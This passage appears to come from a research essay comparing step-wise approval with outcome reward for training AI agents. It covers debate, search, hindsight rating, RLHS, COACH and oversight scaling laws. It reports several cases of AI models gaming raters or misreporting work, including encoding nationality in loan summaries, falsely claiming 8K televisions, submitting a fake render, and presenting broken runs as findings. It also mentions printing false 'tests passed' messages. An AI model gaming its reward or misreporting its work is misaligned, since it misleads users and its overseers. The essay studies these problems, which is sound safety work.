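Suppose an agent defends a bad opening with an argument of 100 claims about later positions. One claim is false, but each is too hard for either the agent or the critic to settle. The critic may be certain that the opening is bad and still have only a 1% chance of picking out the false claim. A judge who approves whenever the critic finds no error usually passes the bad opening, while a judge who rejects every argument that neither side can check also rejects good openings with equally difficult arguments.

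One solution is to make the debater write out the entire argument in a form that people can judge, but this brings back the problem of length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose different rules. A prover, Alice, breaks the main claim into smaller ones. An estimator, Bob, gives a probability for each and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a probability she disputes and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate repeats on that claim until it reaches something a person can judge.

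If Alice has hidden an error that even she can't locate, she can't reliably show that any of Bob's probabilities is wrong, and Bob wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice using computation comparable to hers.

But honest provers lose some debates they should win. An honest Alice is sure to win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't overturn the conclusion. Suppose her argument needs all 100 claims to be true, and Bob gives each a probability of 98%. If the claims are independent, the chance that all of them hold is only 13%, so small errors in Bob's probabilities are enough to defeat a correct argument. If her argument needed only 90 of the 100 claims, its chance of holding would be above 99.9%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this more tolerant kind of argument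 to a program with many overlapping tests, none of which has to be decisive.

For a step rater, this rule is safe but rejects some good moves. The case for a sacrifice that works only if every move in a long sequence is right is a typical unstable argument, and the protocol would reject it because it can't distinguish it from a false one. It would accept a sacrifice that leaves several good ways to continue. The ceiling therefore rises much more for robust plans than for precise ones.

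The guarantee is also still theoretical. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error that an earlier definition of stability had introduced into the main theorem.

### Searching ahead

A rater could also try out continuations before scoring a step. AlphaZero shows how much foresight this can add. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before choosing a move, the program explores hundreds of continuations, favouring moves that have done well so far and high-probability moves it has rarely tried. When a continuation reaches a new position, the program averages the network's estimate of who will win from there into the record of each move that led to it. It then usually plays the move it has explored most.

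Silver and colleagues measured the benefit of search in AlphaGo Zero, which has the same basic design. When the network picked moves without looking ahead, its Elo rating fell from 5,185 to 3,055. At that difference, the version without search should win about one game in 200,000 against the full version.

The search also works as a rater during training. The network learns to choose the moves that the search preferred, which makes the next search better. On this part of the training, each move learns from its own search and not from the result of the game, much as in MONA. The whole training objective, apart from a term that keeps the network's weights small, is to minimise

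$$\left(z - v(s)\right)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log p(a)$$

Here *p*(*a*) is the probability that the network gives move *a*, and π(*a*) is the share of the search that went to that move. The second term therefore trains the network to copy the search. In the first term, *v*(*s*) is the network's estimate for position *s*, and *z* is the game's result, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Without the first term, the value estimates would have no connection to winning, and the search could rely only on continuations that reached the end of the game. AlphaZero's search therefore still depends on outcomes, because the estimates it uses for positions where it stops are trained on game results.

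Search can work with an evaluation that wasn't learned from results. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with an evaluation that its designers had largely written and tuned by hand. The program applied judgments that people could understand to millions of positions per second, and this produced play that people could not match. This is the best precedent for raising a human rater's ceiling through search alone. But Deep Blue could use the exact rules of chess to work out what each move leads to, and programs that learned from outcomes are now far stronger.

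Looking further ahead also takes much more computation. If each step has ten plausible options, a thousand times more computing power adds only three steps to an exhaustive search. A good evaluation reduces the computation needed by ruling out most options early, but the rater must already have one.

More search can make a flawed evaluation worse. Suppose a search ends in 1,000 positions, each really worth 5, and the rater's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will typically be about 8.2. A rater who scores a step by the best continuation found will therefore overrate it, and more so as the search widens. AlphaZero reduces this problem by averaging its estimates, and the results of its games correct recurring errors.

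Most long tasks don't have exact rules, so the rater would need a simulator. Farquhar and colleagues consider two ways to use a simulator. In the first, the rater finishes the task in the simulator and scores the step by the result. This doesn't reward hacks that the rater is very unlikely to complete, but the agent may learn to nudge the rater into completing one without noticing. This happened in the loan experiment, where the frozen model picked up hints about nationality from the summaries.

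In the other, the agent finishes the task in the simulator. If the simulator is perfect, the agent has much the same incentives as in ordinary RL. The remaining protection is that the agent can't learn to exploit features of the real world that the simulator leaves out. For example, if the 9 for Hidden comes from a bug in the scoring software, a search will recommend exploiting the bug if it runs that software, but not if it follows the written rules.

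### Asking a stronger predictor

Instead of searching, the rater could consult a prediction market, a research team or a more capable model. Farquhar and colleagues rank this as less safe than the rater's own forecast but safer than playing the task out in a simulator. It creates a principal–agent problem, because the rater wants to know whether a step is good, but the predictor may only have a reason to forecast the step's score. As in the loan example, a predictor can foresee a high score without mentioning that it would come from an undesired strategy.

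In the two-move game, a prediction market on the final score will value Sacrifice at 9 whether Hidden is a brilliant move or exploits a bug. The forecast is accurate in both cases, so the rater can't use it to tell them apart.

The rater could instead have traders bet on the verdict of a later audit. Suppose Hidden exploits a bug, and auditors who discover this change its score from 9 to 0. If they discover it with probability *c*, traders should value Sacrifice at 9(1 − *c*). That is more than Plain's 6 unless *c* is at least 1/3. The audit also has to examine what happened in real games, so the rating again depends on outcomes.

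Debate handles this problem better than a market does. A trader earns money by predicting the score and gains nothing from explaining it, while a critic who knows about the bug can win by pointing it out, if the judge can check the claim. But if the debaters learn to cooperate, both may keep quiet about the bug.

### How well do AI models judge long work?

Language models would probably provide most of this help, and they would have to judge work that takes people hours or days. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* warns that an AI judge has the same limitations as the AI workers it grades. In one example, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake 3D render. To catch it, a judge has to open the project and inspect the geometry, and a model that can't operate the software reliably won't do that. In such cases, judging the work is no easier than doing it because both take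 the same skill.

The same article cites GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work. Its automated grader agreed with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. That gap is small, but it was measured on finished work, and a step rater has to judge unfinished work.

The research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own work, and the best models met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A rater with the same blind spot would approve both the faulty set-up and the conclusion.

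A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including those two, met Epoch's standard for employees.

An AI judge may also favour its own output, but this doesn't always matter in training. If a rater adds the same bonus to everything the agent writes, the bonus cancels, because step-wise training only compares the agent's own options in the same situation. The bonus does harm if it is larger for options that resemble what the rater would have done. A rater that is a copy of the agent would then favour the agent's usual moves over a better but unfamiliar one. That lowers the ceiling on moves like Sacrifice, where the rater most needs help.

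Evidence on the size of this bias is mixed. Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability doesn't reduce self-preference and can make it worse, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026). *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) found that judges favoured stories from their own model family or trained character only slightly. Both findings may be right, since judging a story is very different from judging a research project.

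AI judges have other biases that an agent could learn to exploit. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) summarises guidance from Google that such judges may favour longer answers, give too much weight to grammar and formatting, and change their verdicts when the options appear in a different order. In a debate about each step, a critic could point out that an answer is long and empty, but an AI judge biased towards length may still favour the longer argument.

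Some of this may already affect released models. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wants (*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026). This is one user's impression and doesn't show how OpenAI trained the model, but training against an AI rater's weaknesses would produce this behavior.

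### Can the rater keep up with the agent?

An assisted rater improves as AI improves, since better models make better critics, helpers and judges. The agent improves at the same time, so the question is which of them gains more. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with four games in which a guard tries to stop an opponent that is usually more capable. They gave every model separate Elo ratings for playing as guard and as opponent, and compared these with its general ability, for which they used its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' replies. The guard's chance of winning is

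$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

where *E<sub>G</sub>* is the guard's rating in the game and *E<sub>H</sub>* is the opponent's.

The table gives their estimates of how often oversight succeeds against an opponent whose general rating is 400 points higher. With that gap, people would prefer the opponent's replies about ten times out of eleven.

| Game | What the guard has to do | Success rate |
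|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the debater with the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly the enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate looks best, but a judge who tosses a coin would be right 50% of the time. These estimates also assume the best possible use of intermediate models, where the guard oversees a slightly stronger model, which oversees a stronger one, and so on. Every link has to hold, and five links that each hold 90% of the time will all hold only 59% of the time. Such chains help most when guards have an advantage over opponents of equal ability. When opponents have that advantage, Engels and colleagues find that a single link is usually best.

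How the ratings change with general ability says more about the future than the success rates do. Suppose a guard gains *m<sub>G</sub>* points in the game for each point of general ability, and an opponent gains *m<sub>H</sub>*. If the rater's general ability rises by Δ<sub>rater</sub> and the agent's by Δ<sub>agent</sub>, the rater keeps up only if

$$m_G\,\Delta_{\text{rater}} \;\ge\; m_H\,\Delta_{\text{agent}}$$

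In Backdoor Code, opponents gained more from general ability than guards did, so a rater would have to improve faster than the agent to keep up. However, the more capable models were better only at writing backdoors that worked, not at hiding them. In Debate on a set of factual questions, judges improved with general ability while debaters barely did, so a judge who never improved would do about as well against stronger debaters as against weaker ones.

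This is encouraging for safety, but the ceiling rises with the agent only if stronger debaters make the same judge more accurate. Recchia and colleagues report that this happened in some earlier experiments, but warn that the trend may not hold on harder problems. Engels and colleagues didn't see this improvement. Both kinds of experiment also kept the questions the same as the debaters improved, while a more capable agent proposes steps that are harder to judge. The exact rates are out of date because the models are well over a year old and Engels and colleagues told them to deceive instead of training them to.

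Shah's hope that helpers will keep the overseer ahead of the agent is most plausible when a stronger agent can also give better reasons and a rater can check them piece by piece. Proofs and well-tested programs meet these conditions, so for them the ceiling could rise about as fast as the agent's ability. It will probably rise more slowly for plans that depend on an exact sequence of steps or on judgments the agent can't put into words. Search can help with both, but the searches that have most exceeded human play relied on an evaluation trained on millions of game results.

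## Can observations made during an episode stand in for outcome reward?

Observations made during an episode can tell a rater some of what it would otherwise have to predict. For example, when a coding agent edits a file, runs the program and gets an error, the rater can read that error before scoring the next edit. If such observations provided enough information, a rater with little foresight might still give good scores without waiting for the final outcome. Whether this works depends on who uses the observations and when they use them.

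| Who uses the observation | Example from a coding task | Which scores improve |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, before its next step | It reads the error and adds a missing import | None, but the agent can react |
| The rater, before scoring the next step | The rater knows that the same fix has already failed twice | Those of later steps |
| The rater, before scoring the step that caused it | The rater sees that the edit stopped the program from running | That of the step itself |
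| The rater, after the whole episode (hindsight rating) | The rater sees that a file format chosen at step 5 caused a crash at step 180 | Those of all steps, including early ones |

### Reacting to what happens

A step-rated agent chooses each step based on its current state, so it can respond to events that nobody predicted. The rater only has to recognise a sensible response when a web page fails to load, without knowing in advance which page will fail.

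Long tasks are much easier when an agent can notice and undo its mistakes. An agent that chooses correctly 90% of the time will rarely complete a 50-step task without a mistake. But if it notices every mistake immediately and can always undo it with one extra step, it finishes in about 61 steps on average.

Shah gives the example of an agent booking a table at a restaurant. A careless rater might approve of clicking on "Menu". When scoring the next step, the rater can see that this didn't help. They should then approve of going back, and they are unlikely to immediately repeat the mistake. Shah expects the resulting agent to be somewhat inefficient but not useless.

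Hiding later steps from a rater takes some care when a model scores steps in batches. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a study of agents that edit video, uses a judge that reviews ten completed turns at a time. The judge is instructed to cite only evidence available by the turn it is scoring, but it can see the later turns in the batch, and they could influence its score even if it doesn't cite them. The paper acknowledges that its validation checks can't prove a judgment correct or eliminate reward hacking.

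### Seeing what a step did

For agents that operate a computer, Shah recommends letting the rater see the immediate result of each step before scoring it. He thinks this is safe and would prevent a lot of silly errors. It relaxes the rule in the MONA paper (Farquhar et al.) that approval must not depend on observed consequences. The paper's incentive theorem still holds, because it already allows approval to depend on the state that an action directly produces. However, the agent gains a new way to cheat within a single step, such as printing a false message that all tests have passed.

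Seeing the result of an action helps a rater more when the result is hard to predict. A rater can learn a lot from seeing the page behind an unfamiliar link, because it could be almost anything. The rules of chess fully determine the position after a move, so the rater learns nothing new by seeing it. Ngo's definition of approval leaves out the resulting state for a related reason. Knowing the next state helps little when the rater has to judge consequences many steps ahead.

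*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) describes raters of both kinds for agents that use graphical interfaces. One sees the history and the current screen, and judges whether a proposed action is a reasonable plan. The other compares the screens before and after the action, and judges whether it had the expected result. On a sample of 200 steps, the first agreed with human experts about 89% of the time and the second about 91%. The gap doesn't measure the value of seeing the result, because the experts answered a different question in each case.

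A click can take effect and still be the wrong choice. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) therefore has a critic score each step twice, once for whether the action took effect and once for whether its purpose was right. The next screen usually shows whether the action took effect, but judging its purpose can still require foresight. The critic also looks at later steps, which makes its scoring closer to hindsight rating.

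*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) trains agents on whatever follows each action, such as a user's reply, a program's output or a changed screen. A judge uses this to vote several times on whether the action was good, bad or neutral, and the majority vote becomes the action's score. For example, a user who repeats a request is probably dissatisfied. If the reply contains a correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judge turns it into a hint. The agent's own model, with the hint added to its prompt, then serves as a teacher, and the agent learns to make the teacher's word choices more likely. In simulations with users from several professions, the agent adapted to each user's preferences in about ten sessions.

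For a personal assistant, immediate observations can provide much of the information that an outcome reward would, because the user's next message often shows whether the last reply was good. For longer tasks, Wang and colleagues combine the step scores with outcome rewards. *ClawGUI* (2026) also combines the two, using a judge that compares the screens before and after each action and sees the earlier actions.

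### A surprise that comes one move too late

A simple calculation shows why immediate results aren't enough on longer tasks. Suppose the rater estimates the value of every state when the agent reaches it, and scores each step by how much the estimate changes. If V̂(*s*) is the estimate for state *s*, a step from *s* to *s′* scores V̂(*s′*) − V̂(*s*). Over an episode of *T* steps, the intermediate estimates cancel, as in reward shaping:

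$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[\hat{V}(s_{t+1}) - \hat{V}(s_t)\right] = \hat{V}(s_T) - \hat{V}(s_0)$$

If the rater sees how the episode ended, the last estimate equals the real outcome. The scores then add up to the outcome minus the first estimate, even if the rater misjudged every position in between.

In the two-move game, take the rater who expects Obvious after Sacrifice:

| Moment | Rater's estimate | Score for the move just played |
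|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | |
| After Sacrifice | 2 | −4 |
| After Hidden | 9 | +7 |

The total is +3, which correctly puts this line 3 points above Plain. These numbers match the rater's advantages, but here the rater didn't have to foresee the +7.

As before, full-horizon training on these scores teaches the agent to make the sacrifice, while step-wise training teaches it to open with Plain. By the end of the game, the rater knows that the sacrifice worked, but the score reflecting that knowledge goes to Hidden. Playing the same line a thousand times would produce the same −4 each time, unless the rater revised the estimates between episodes, which would be learning from outcomes.

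This kind of scoring generally gives credit to the step at which the rater changes their mind, which may come long after the step that made the difference. The purpose of move 15 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee became clear with move 37, so training would have to pass scores back across 22 moves to credit it.

Some current methods address this. *TRACE* scores each turn by the change in an estimated value and notes that these scores cancel in the same way. It gives up exact cancellation to pass credit back over several turns, and it also trains on the final outcome. *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* scores every turn but adds its estimate of the answer's overall quality only to the final one. Earlier turns receive credit from that estimate only because training passes it back.

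### Waiting for the reply

Ngo explains the same problem with an agent that sends an email. In step-wise training, the rater has to decide immediately whether the email was good. In full-horizon training, the rater can give it a score of 0 and wait for the response. When the response makes it clearer how good the email was, the rater scores the agent, and training passes that score back to the email.

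Suppose the agent writes to a supplier, and forty steps later the supplier offers a discount. A step-wise rater who sees the offer can only reward the latest step, which was opening the inbox. The agent learns to open the inbox, but it learns nothing about how to write to suppliers.

The rater could instead wait for the reply and then score the email. Shah suggested this approach to Ngo, with the rater looking at what happened over the whole episode and then approving or disapproving of each action. Most deep RL algorithms don't use their rewards until an episode is over anyway, so they would need little change.

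In the two-move game, hindsight rating solves the problem completely. A rater who has seen the game end in 9 gives Sacrifice 9 − 6 = +3. If the agent follows Sacrifice with Obvious, the rater gives it 2 − 6 = −4. An agent that plays Hidden with probability *p* therefore gets an average score for Sacrifice of

$$3p - 4(1-p) = 7p - 4$$

This is positive once *p* exceeds 4/7, the same threshold as in ordinary RL. The algorithm is still step-wise, but the rater now does the credit assignment.

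Ngo objected that this also restores the incentive that step-wise training was meant to remove. Suppose an agent's first ten steps manipulate the rater into thinking the resulting state is wonderful. A rater who watches the whole sequence before scoring will approve of all ten steps, and training will reinforce them. Full-horizon training with a high reward on the tenth step would do the same. Ngo called this semi-myopia. He thought it would make step-wise training more competitive but also more open to manipulation. Shah agreed that if developers are worried about manipulation over a certain number of steps, they shouldn't let the agent take that many before the rater scores them.

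Hindsight rating can still be safer than an automatic outcome reward, because the rater may recognise a hack after seeing it. Shah mentions a boat-racing agent that went round in circles because this earned it more reward. A person scoring its actions would not have approved, even after watching the whole race. But if a hack still looks good to the rater afterwards, it gets full credit, and so does every step that set it up.

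*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) automates this kind of judgment. After an attempt succeeds, the method estimates how necessary each action was for the success and raises or lowers its credit accordingly. This addresses a weakness of methods that give every step the same credit, but it works only after the outcome is known.

### Simulated hindsight for a shopping assistant

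The best evidence for hindsight comes from a task where a rater relying on foresight was easy to mislead. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers. The chatbot knew the features of three products, and the customer had to ask it which ones met a requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television.

In ordinary RLHF, a language model playing the customer rated the conversation straight away. In Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), the simulated customer first decided what to buy, then a language model simulated what the customer would discover about the product, and the customer gave a rating only after that.

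Liang and colleagues also measured how well customers really did. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,500 when the cheapest suitable model was $1,000 scored 0.67.

When Llama-2-7b, a small open model, was trained on immediate ratings, customer satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the customers' true utility averaged −0.71. At least 71% of customers must therefore have bought something unsuitable. Training with simulated hindsight lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised true utility to +0.18. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of the televisions had 8K resolution when none did, while the one trained with simulated hindsight said that no television met the requirement.

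A study with 200 people, using another small model, gave similar results:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is a striking failure of foresight. People rated the two chatbots almost equally until they found out what they had bought.

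Hindsight helps here because the chatbot can change what a customer expects from a television but not the television's resolution. The simulator works out the consequences without seeing the chatbot's claims about the products, so the chatbot gains nothing by misrepresenting them. This holds even if the simulator is inaccurate. When the chatbot's own model served as the simulator, true utility was still +0.12.

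The rater needs to see far enough ahead, though. Liang and colleagues show that if a rater sees the first *N* steps of the consequences, later steps can change a comparison by at most a fraction γ<sup>*N*+1</sup> of the full range of possible totals, where γ is the discount factor. With 20 steps, this limit is 11% for a discount factor of 0.9 and 81% for 0.99, because late consequences matter much more at the higher value.

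### The same idea in the loan task

Farquhar and colleagues got the opposite result when they based approval on simulated outcomes in their loan task. They gave each of the agent's summaries to a frozen model, let that model decide on the loan, and used the resulting reward as the approval for the summary. Training was still step-wise, and the agent's own later decisions did not affect the approval.

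Reward hacking still came back, because the agent learned to let an applicant's nationality affect the tone of the summary, and the tone affected the frozen model's decision. A frozen model prevents an agent from coordinating with its future self, but the agent can still learn what influences the frozen model. Ordinary RL went through a similar stage early in training on this task, when the agent's summaries exploited the decision-maker's existing tendencies. The agent learned to coordinate its summaries with its decisions only later.

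The outcomes in the two experiments measured different things. In the shop, the simulated outcome reflected what customers wanted, so the chatbot could improve its ratings by helping them choose well. In the loan task, the outcome rewarded relying on nationality, which the designers had ruled out. Hindsight corrects raters the agent has misled, but it also brings any fault in the outcome into their scores.

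Farquhar and colleagues instead classify the chatbot's false claims as single-step hacks and warn that using hindsight reintroduces multi-step hacks. For future superhuman models, they recommend keeping approval based on foresight and using other methods, such as assisted raters, to catch single-step hacks. Catching the false claim about 8K would have been easy in the shopping task, because a rater with the product list could have spotted it without simulating anything. Catching bad advice would be harder where no such list exists and a rater could tell it was bad only from its consequences.

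### Six ways to build approval

Approval can therefore depend on outcomes to different degrees. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe. The last column of the table applies each one to the two-move game. It assumes that the 9 for Hidden comes from a bug that the agent has learned to exploit and the rater doesn't know about. The agent will open with Sacrifice if that move scores more than Plain's 6.

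| How the rater arrives at the approval | Score for Sacrifice |
|---|---|
| Predicts how the task would go if the rater finished it | 2 |
| Predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on, without watching | 2 |
| Asks a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market | 9 if the predictor knows about the bug |
| Finishes the task personally, in a simulator or in reality | 2, or 9 if the agent can nudge the rater into playing Hidden |
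| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | 9 if the simulator contains the bug |
| Watches the real episode and repeats the calculation of ordinary RL | 9 |

If the 9 were real, the same scores would show the cost of caution, since the two safest methods would miss the best opening.

RLHS and the frozen-model experiment both belong near the fourth row, because someone other than the agent completes the task and the simulated result determines the score. RLHS made its agent more honest, while the frozen-model experiment brought a hack back. Whether a method does harm therefore depends on whether the developers can trust the outcome, as well as on the method's place on the scale.

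The ordering is based mostly on argument rather than experiments. Heath, who varied the approval in Camera Dropbox, did not test the two methods that use a simulator and lists them as future work. Farquhar and colleagues also leave it to future research to determine which method best balances safety and creativity in a realistic setting.

### Repairing an episode without changing the habit

Observations made during an episode can replace foresight about facts, such as where a link leads, whether a program runs or what a user meant. They also let the agent and the rater correct mistakes that show up early enough.

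When the coding agent that chose an unsuitable file format at step 5 hits a crash at step 180, it can read the error, and the rater can approve of switching to another format. With enough time left, the task may still succeed. But the score for step 5 hasn't changed, so the agent will choose the same format on the next project and hit the same crash. To change that habit, the rater has to rescore step 5 after seeing the crash, or training has to pass a later score back to step 5. Either way, the agent is learning from what happened many steps later.

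When the rater undervalues a good step, the error is harder to correct, because nothing visibly goes wrong when the agent avoids that step. An agent that always opens with Plain finishes with 6, and neither it nor its rater sees anything during the game to suggest that 9 was possible.

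## What if the rater's foresight was itself learned from outcomes?

A rater who values Sacrifice at 2 hasn't seen how this game ends, but has probably seen many others end. The rater may have lost games after giving up pieces, or had a teacher who did. Engineers learn from systems that broke which shortcuts cause trouble. A language model used as a rater has learned from text in which people report what worked, and its developers may also have trained it on tasks with checkable answers.

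People can reason from rules to foresee some things they have never observed. A chess player can work out a forced checkmate in a position nobody has reached before. But in a long task this reasoning usually stops well before the end, and the rater has to judge an unfinished situation from experience. Step approval therefore uses outcomes too, though they are older and mostly come from other people's attempts. In practice, it differs from outcome reward in whether, and how soon, the results of the agent's own episodes reach the rater.

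### Actor–critic learning

A common family of RL algorithms already contains a rater that learns from results. In actor–critic learning, the actor is the policy that chooses steps, and the critic is a learned estimate *V* of the value of each state. When a step earns reward *r* and takes the agent from state *s* to state *s′*, its score is the temporal-difference error:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

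*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) describes this score, δ, as how much better or worse the step went than expected. The algorithm uses δ to make the actor more or less likely to repeat the step. In the simplest version, it also uses δ to correct the critic, moving *V*(*s*) by a fraction α of δ.

The actor is then trained at each step only on that step's score, as in step-wise training. Outcomes still influence early steps, but through the critic and usually over several episodes.

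Suppose the critic starts with the rater's opinion that the position after Sacrifice is worth 2, the agent always follows Sacrifice with Hidden, and α is 0.1. Each time the agent plays this line, the estimate moves a tenth of the way towards 9, so after *n* such games it is 9 − 7 × 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>. After the ninth, it passes 6 and Sacrifice scores higher than Plain. Until then Sacrifice scores lower, so the agent has to keep trying it at random. If it does so in one game in a hundred, nine attempts take about 900 games.

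A rater who reads the result of every episode can do the critic's job. The rater scores Sacrifice before seeing how the current game ends, which follows MONA's rule that approval must not depend on observing what the step led to. But after enough games, the rater approves of Sacrifice because of what it led to in earlier ones. If the 9 comes from a bug that the rater doesn't recognise, training now reinforces the whole two-step hack. Hiding the end of the current episode therefore gives little protection if the rater learns how all the previous ones ended.

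### When a person replaces the critic

MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH), that uses a human trainer's feedback in place of the critic's score. They argue that people judge a step against what the learner has been doing instead of giving it a fixed score. An advantage is also relative to the learner's current behavior.

To test this, they asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden cells. The dog's behaviour was in fact pre-programmed. In the first two episodes it was bad, alright or good, depending on the group, and in the third the dog always took the "alright" route, a detour. The table shows the feedback for the first step of that detour, on a scale from −50 to 50.

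| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad: crossed the forbidden cells | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright: took the detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good: took the shortest permitted route | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step when it was an improvement and punish the same step when it wasn't. This matches advantages only roughly. A dog that repeats its usual detour has an advantage of 0, but the group rating that dog gave clearly negative feedback. A good dog that gets worse should have received the lowest scores but didn't, though the difference between its scores and those of the dog repeating its detour wasn't statistically significant.

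Ratings from different stages of training use different standards, which causes trouble for a fixed model of approval. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a robot with TAMER, an older algorithm that treats feedback as examples of a fixed reward and always picks the step with the highest estimate. They rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects present, it correctly stayed still. After they gave it a single reward for this, it drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the earlier rapid ones combined, so it lowered TAMER's estimate for staying still. Under COACH, any reward for staying still makes staying still more likely.

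If the trainer's feedback equals the advantage over the agent's current policy, COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves convergence for a version that also spreads feedback over earlier steps. The proof uses the fact that, whatever step the agent has just taken, its advantages on later steps average zero:

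$$\mathbb{E}\left[A^{\pi}(s_{t+\tau}, a_{t+\tau}) \mid s_t, a_t\right] = 0 \quad \text{for all } \tau > 0$$

Each advantage compares a step with the agent's own average play, so passing later scores back to an earlier step changes nothing on average. Step-wise and full-horizon training therefore push the agent in the same direction. In the two-move game, step-wise training on a weak rater's advantages failed because those advantages measured each step against a player who never improved. This problem disappears if the scores are updated as the agent's play changes.

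But the rater then has to know how well the agent would currently play from every position. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that a trainer would need to "peer inside" the learner to give exact advantages, and that in practice the trainer has to estimate the learner's policy by watching it. The feedback can be crude, though, since *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) uses only −1, 0 and 1, which give the direction of each correction but not its size.

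One of the researchers used COACH to teach a real robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. For one of them, the trainer taught the robot to follow a ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and gave it a reward of +4 when it arrived. The algorithm spread that reward back over the route, reducing it by only 0.01% for each 33-millisecond step, so a step taken two minutes earlier would still have received about 70% of the credit. The robot therefore learned this behaviour from a score the trainer gave after it had succeeded. TAMER, which can't reinforce a long history of steps, failed to learn the same behaviour.

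In their debate about step-wise training, Shah cited COACH to support his view that people are better at giving approval than rewards. Ngo replied that people already know what they want the agent to do in COACH's tasks. Ngo seems right about the limits of this evidence, since anyone can see how a robot should drive to a cylinder. The experiments don't test whether a trainer can guide an agent towards a strategy that the trainer doesn't know.

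### Between a frozen rater and a critic

How often the rater learns from the agent's results determines what kind of training this is:

| When results reach the rater | What the training amounts to | What happens to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Step approval from a fixed rater | It stays where it is |
| At occasional reviews | Slow policy iteration | It can rise after each review |
| After every episode | Actor–critic RL | It can approach that of outcome reward |

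A rater who never learns from the agent has one clear safety advantage, because the rater's experience predates training and the agent's tricks can't have influenced it. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a MONA agent has no reason to learn opaque strategies because they bring no extra approval. Their argument holds as long as the rater hasn't noticed that such strategies tend to precede high scores.

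Freezing the rater also creates a safety risk. As DeepSeek found with process reward models, an agent trained for a long time against a learned model can come to exploit the model's errors. Somebody has to correct those errors, and the agent's episodes are the best place to find them.

With occasional reviews, the agent trains on the current ratings, then people study what it did and how things turned out, and revise the rater before training resumes. The revision corresponds to raising the value of the position after Sacrifice from 2 to 9. If a good plan needed 20 revisions and reviews took place every three months, the agent would need five years to learn it. Reviewers who follow a whole episode can shorten this time, because they can trace a success back across many steps at once.

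The delay gives people time to check whether a high score reflects a good result before it changes the ratings. But if a hack occurs in 1% of episodes and they read 50, they have only about a 40% chance of seeing it. If they see it but mistake it for a success, the revised ratings will encourage it.

Christiano's proposal allowed for a rater who improves. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, the imagined overseer, Hugh, may use hindsight and many assistants, and his abilities can grow gradually as needed. He can also judge how a chess program explores possible continuations instead of judging its final moves.

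A more recent proposal would update the reward while the agent learns. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes a plan for a neural network that turns signals from the user and the environment into a reward. For a user who wants to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and it could then be fine-tuned on the user's reported satisfaction. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, by Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, studies the general case of an agent that learns a reward function and optimises for it at the same time. One danger is that the agent's behaviour produces the evidence used to train the reward function. If a fitness assistant's flattery makes users report satisfaction, fine-tuning on those reports will increase the reward for flattery.

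Heath varied how many examples his learned rater trained on (512 or 2,048), but not how often it learned from the agent's latest episodes. Researchers could test the effect of update speed directly in Camera Dropbox by retraining the rater on the recorded reward at different intervals. With frequent retraining, the rater would probably come to approve of blocking the camera, even if the agent were still trained on each step using only that step's score.

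### "It worked before"

A rater who never sees what the current step leads to may still judge it by the results of similar steps. Christiano discussed this problem with a commenter on his essay about designing rewards.

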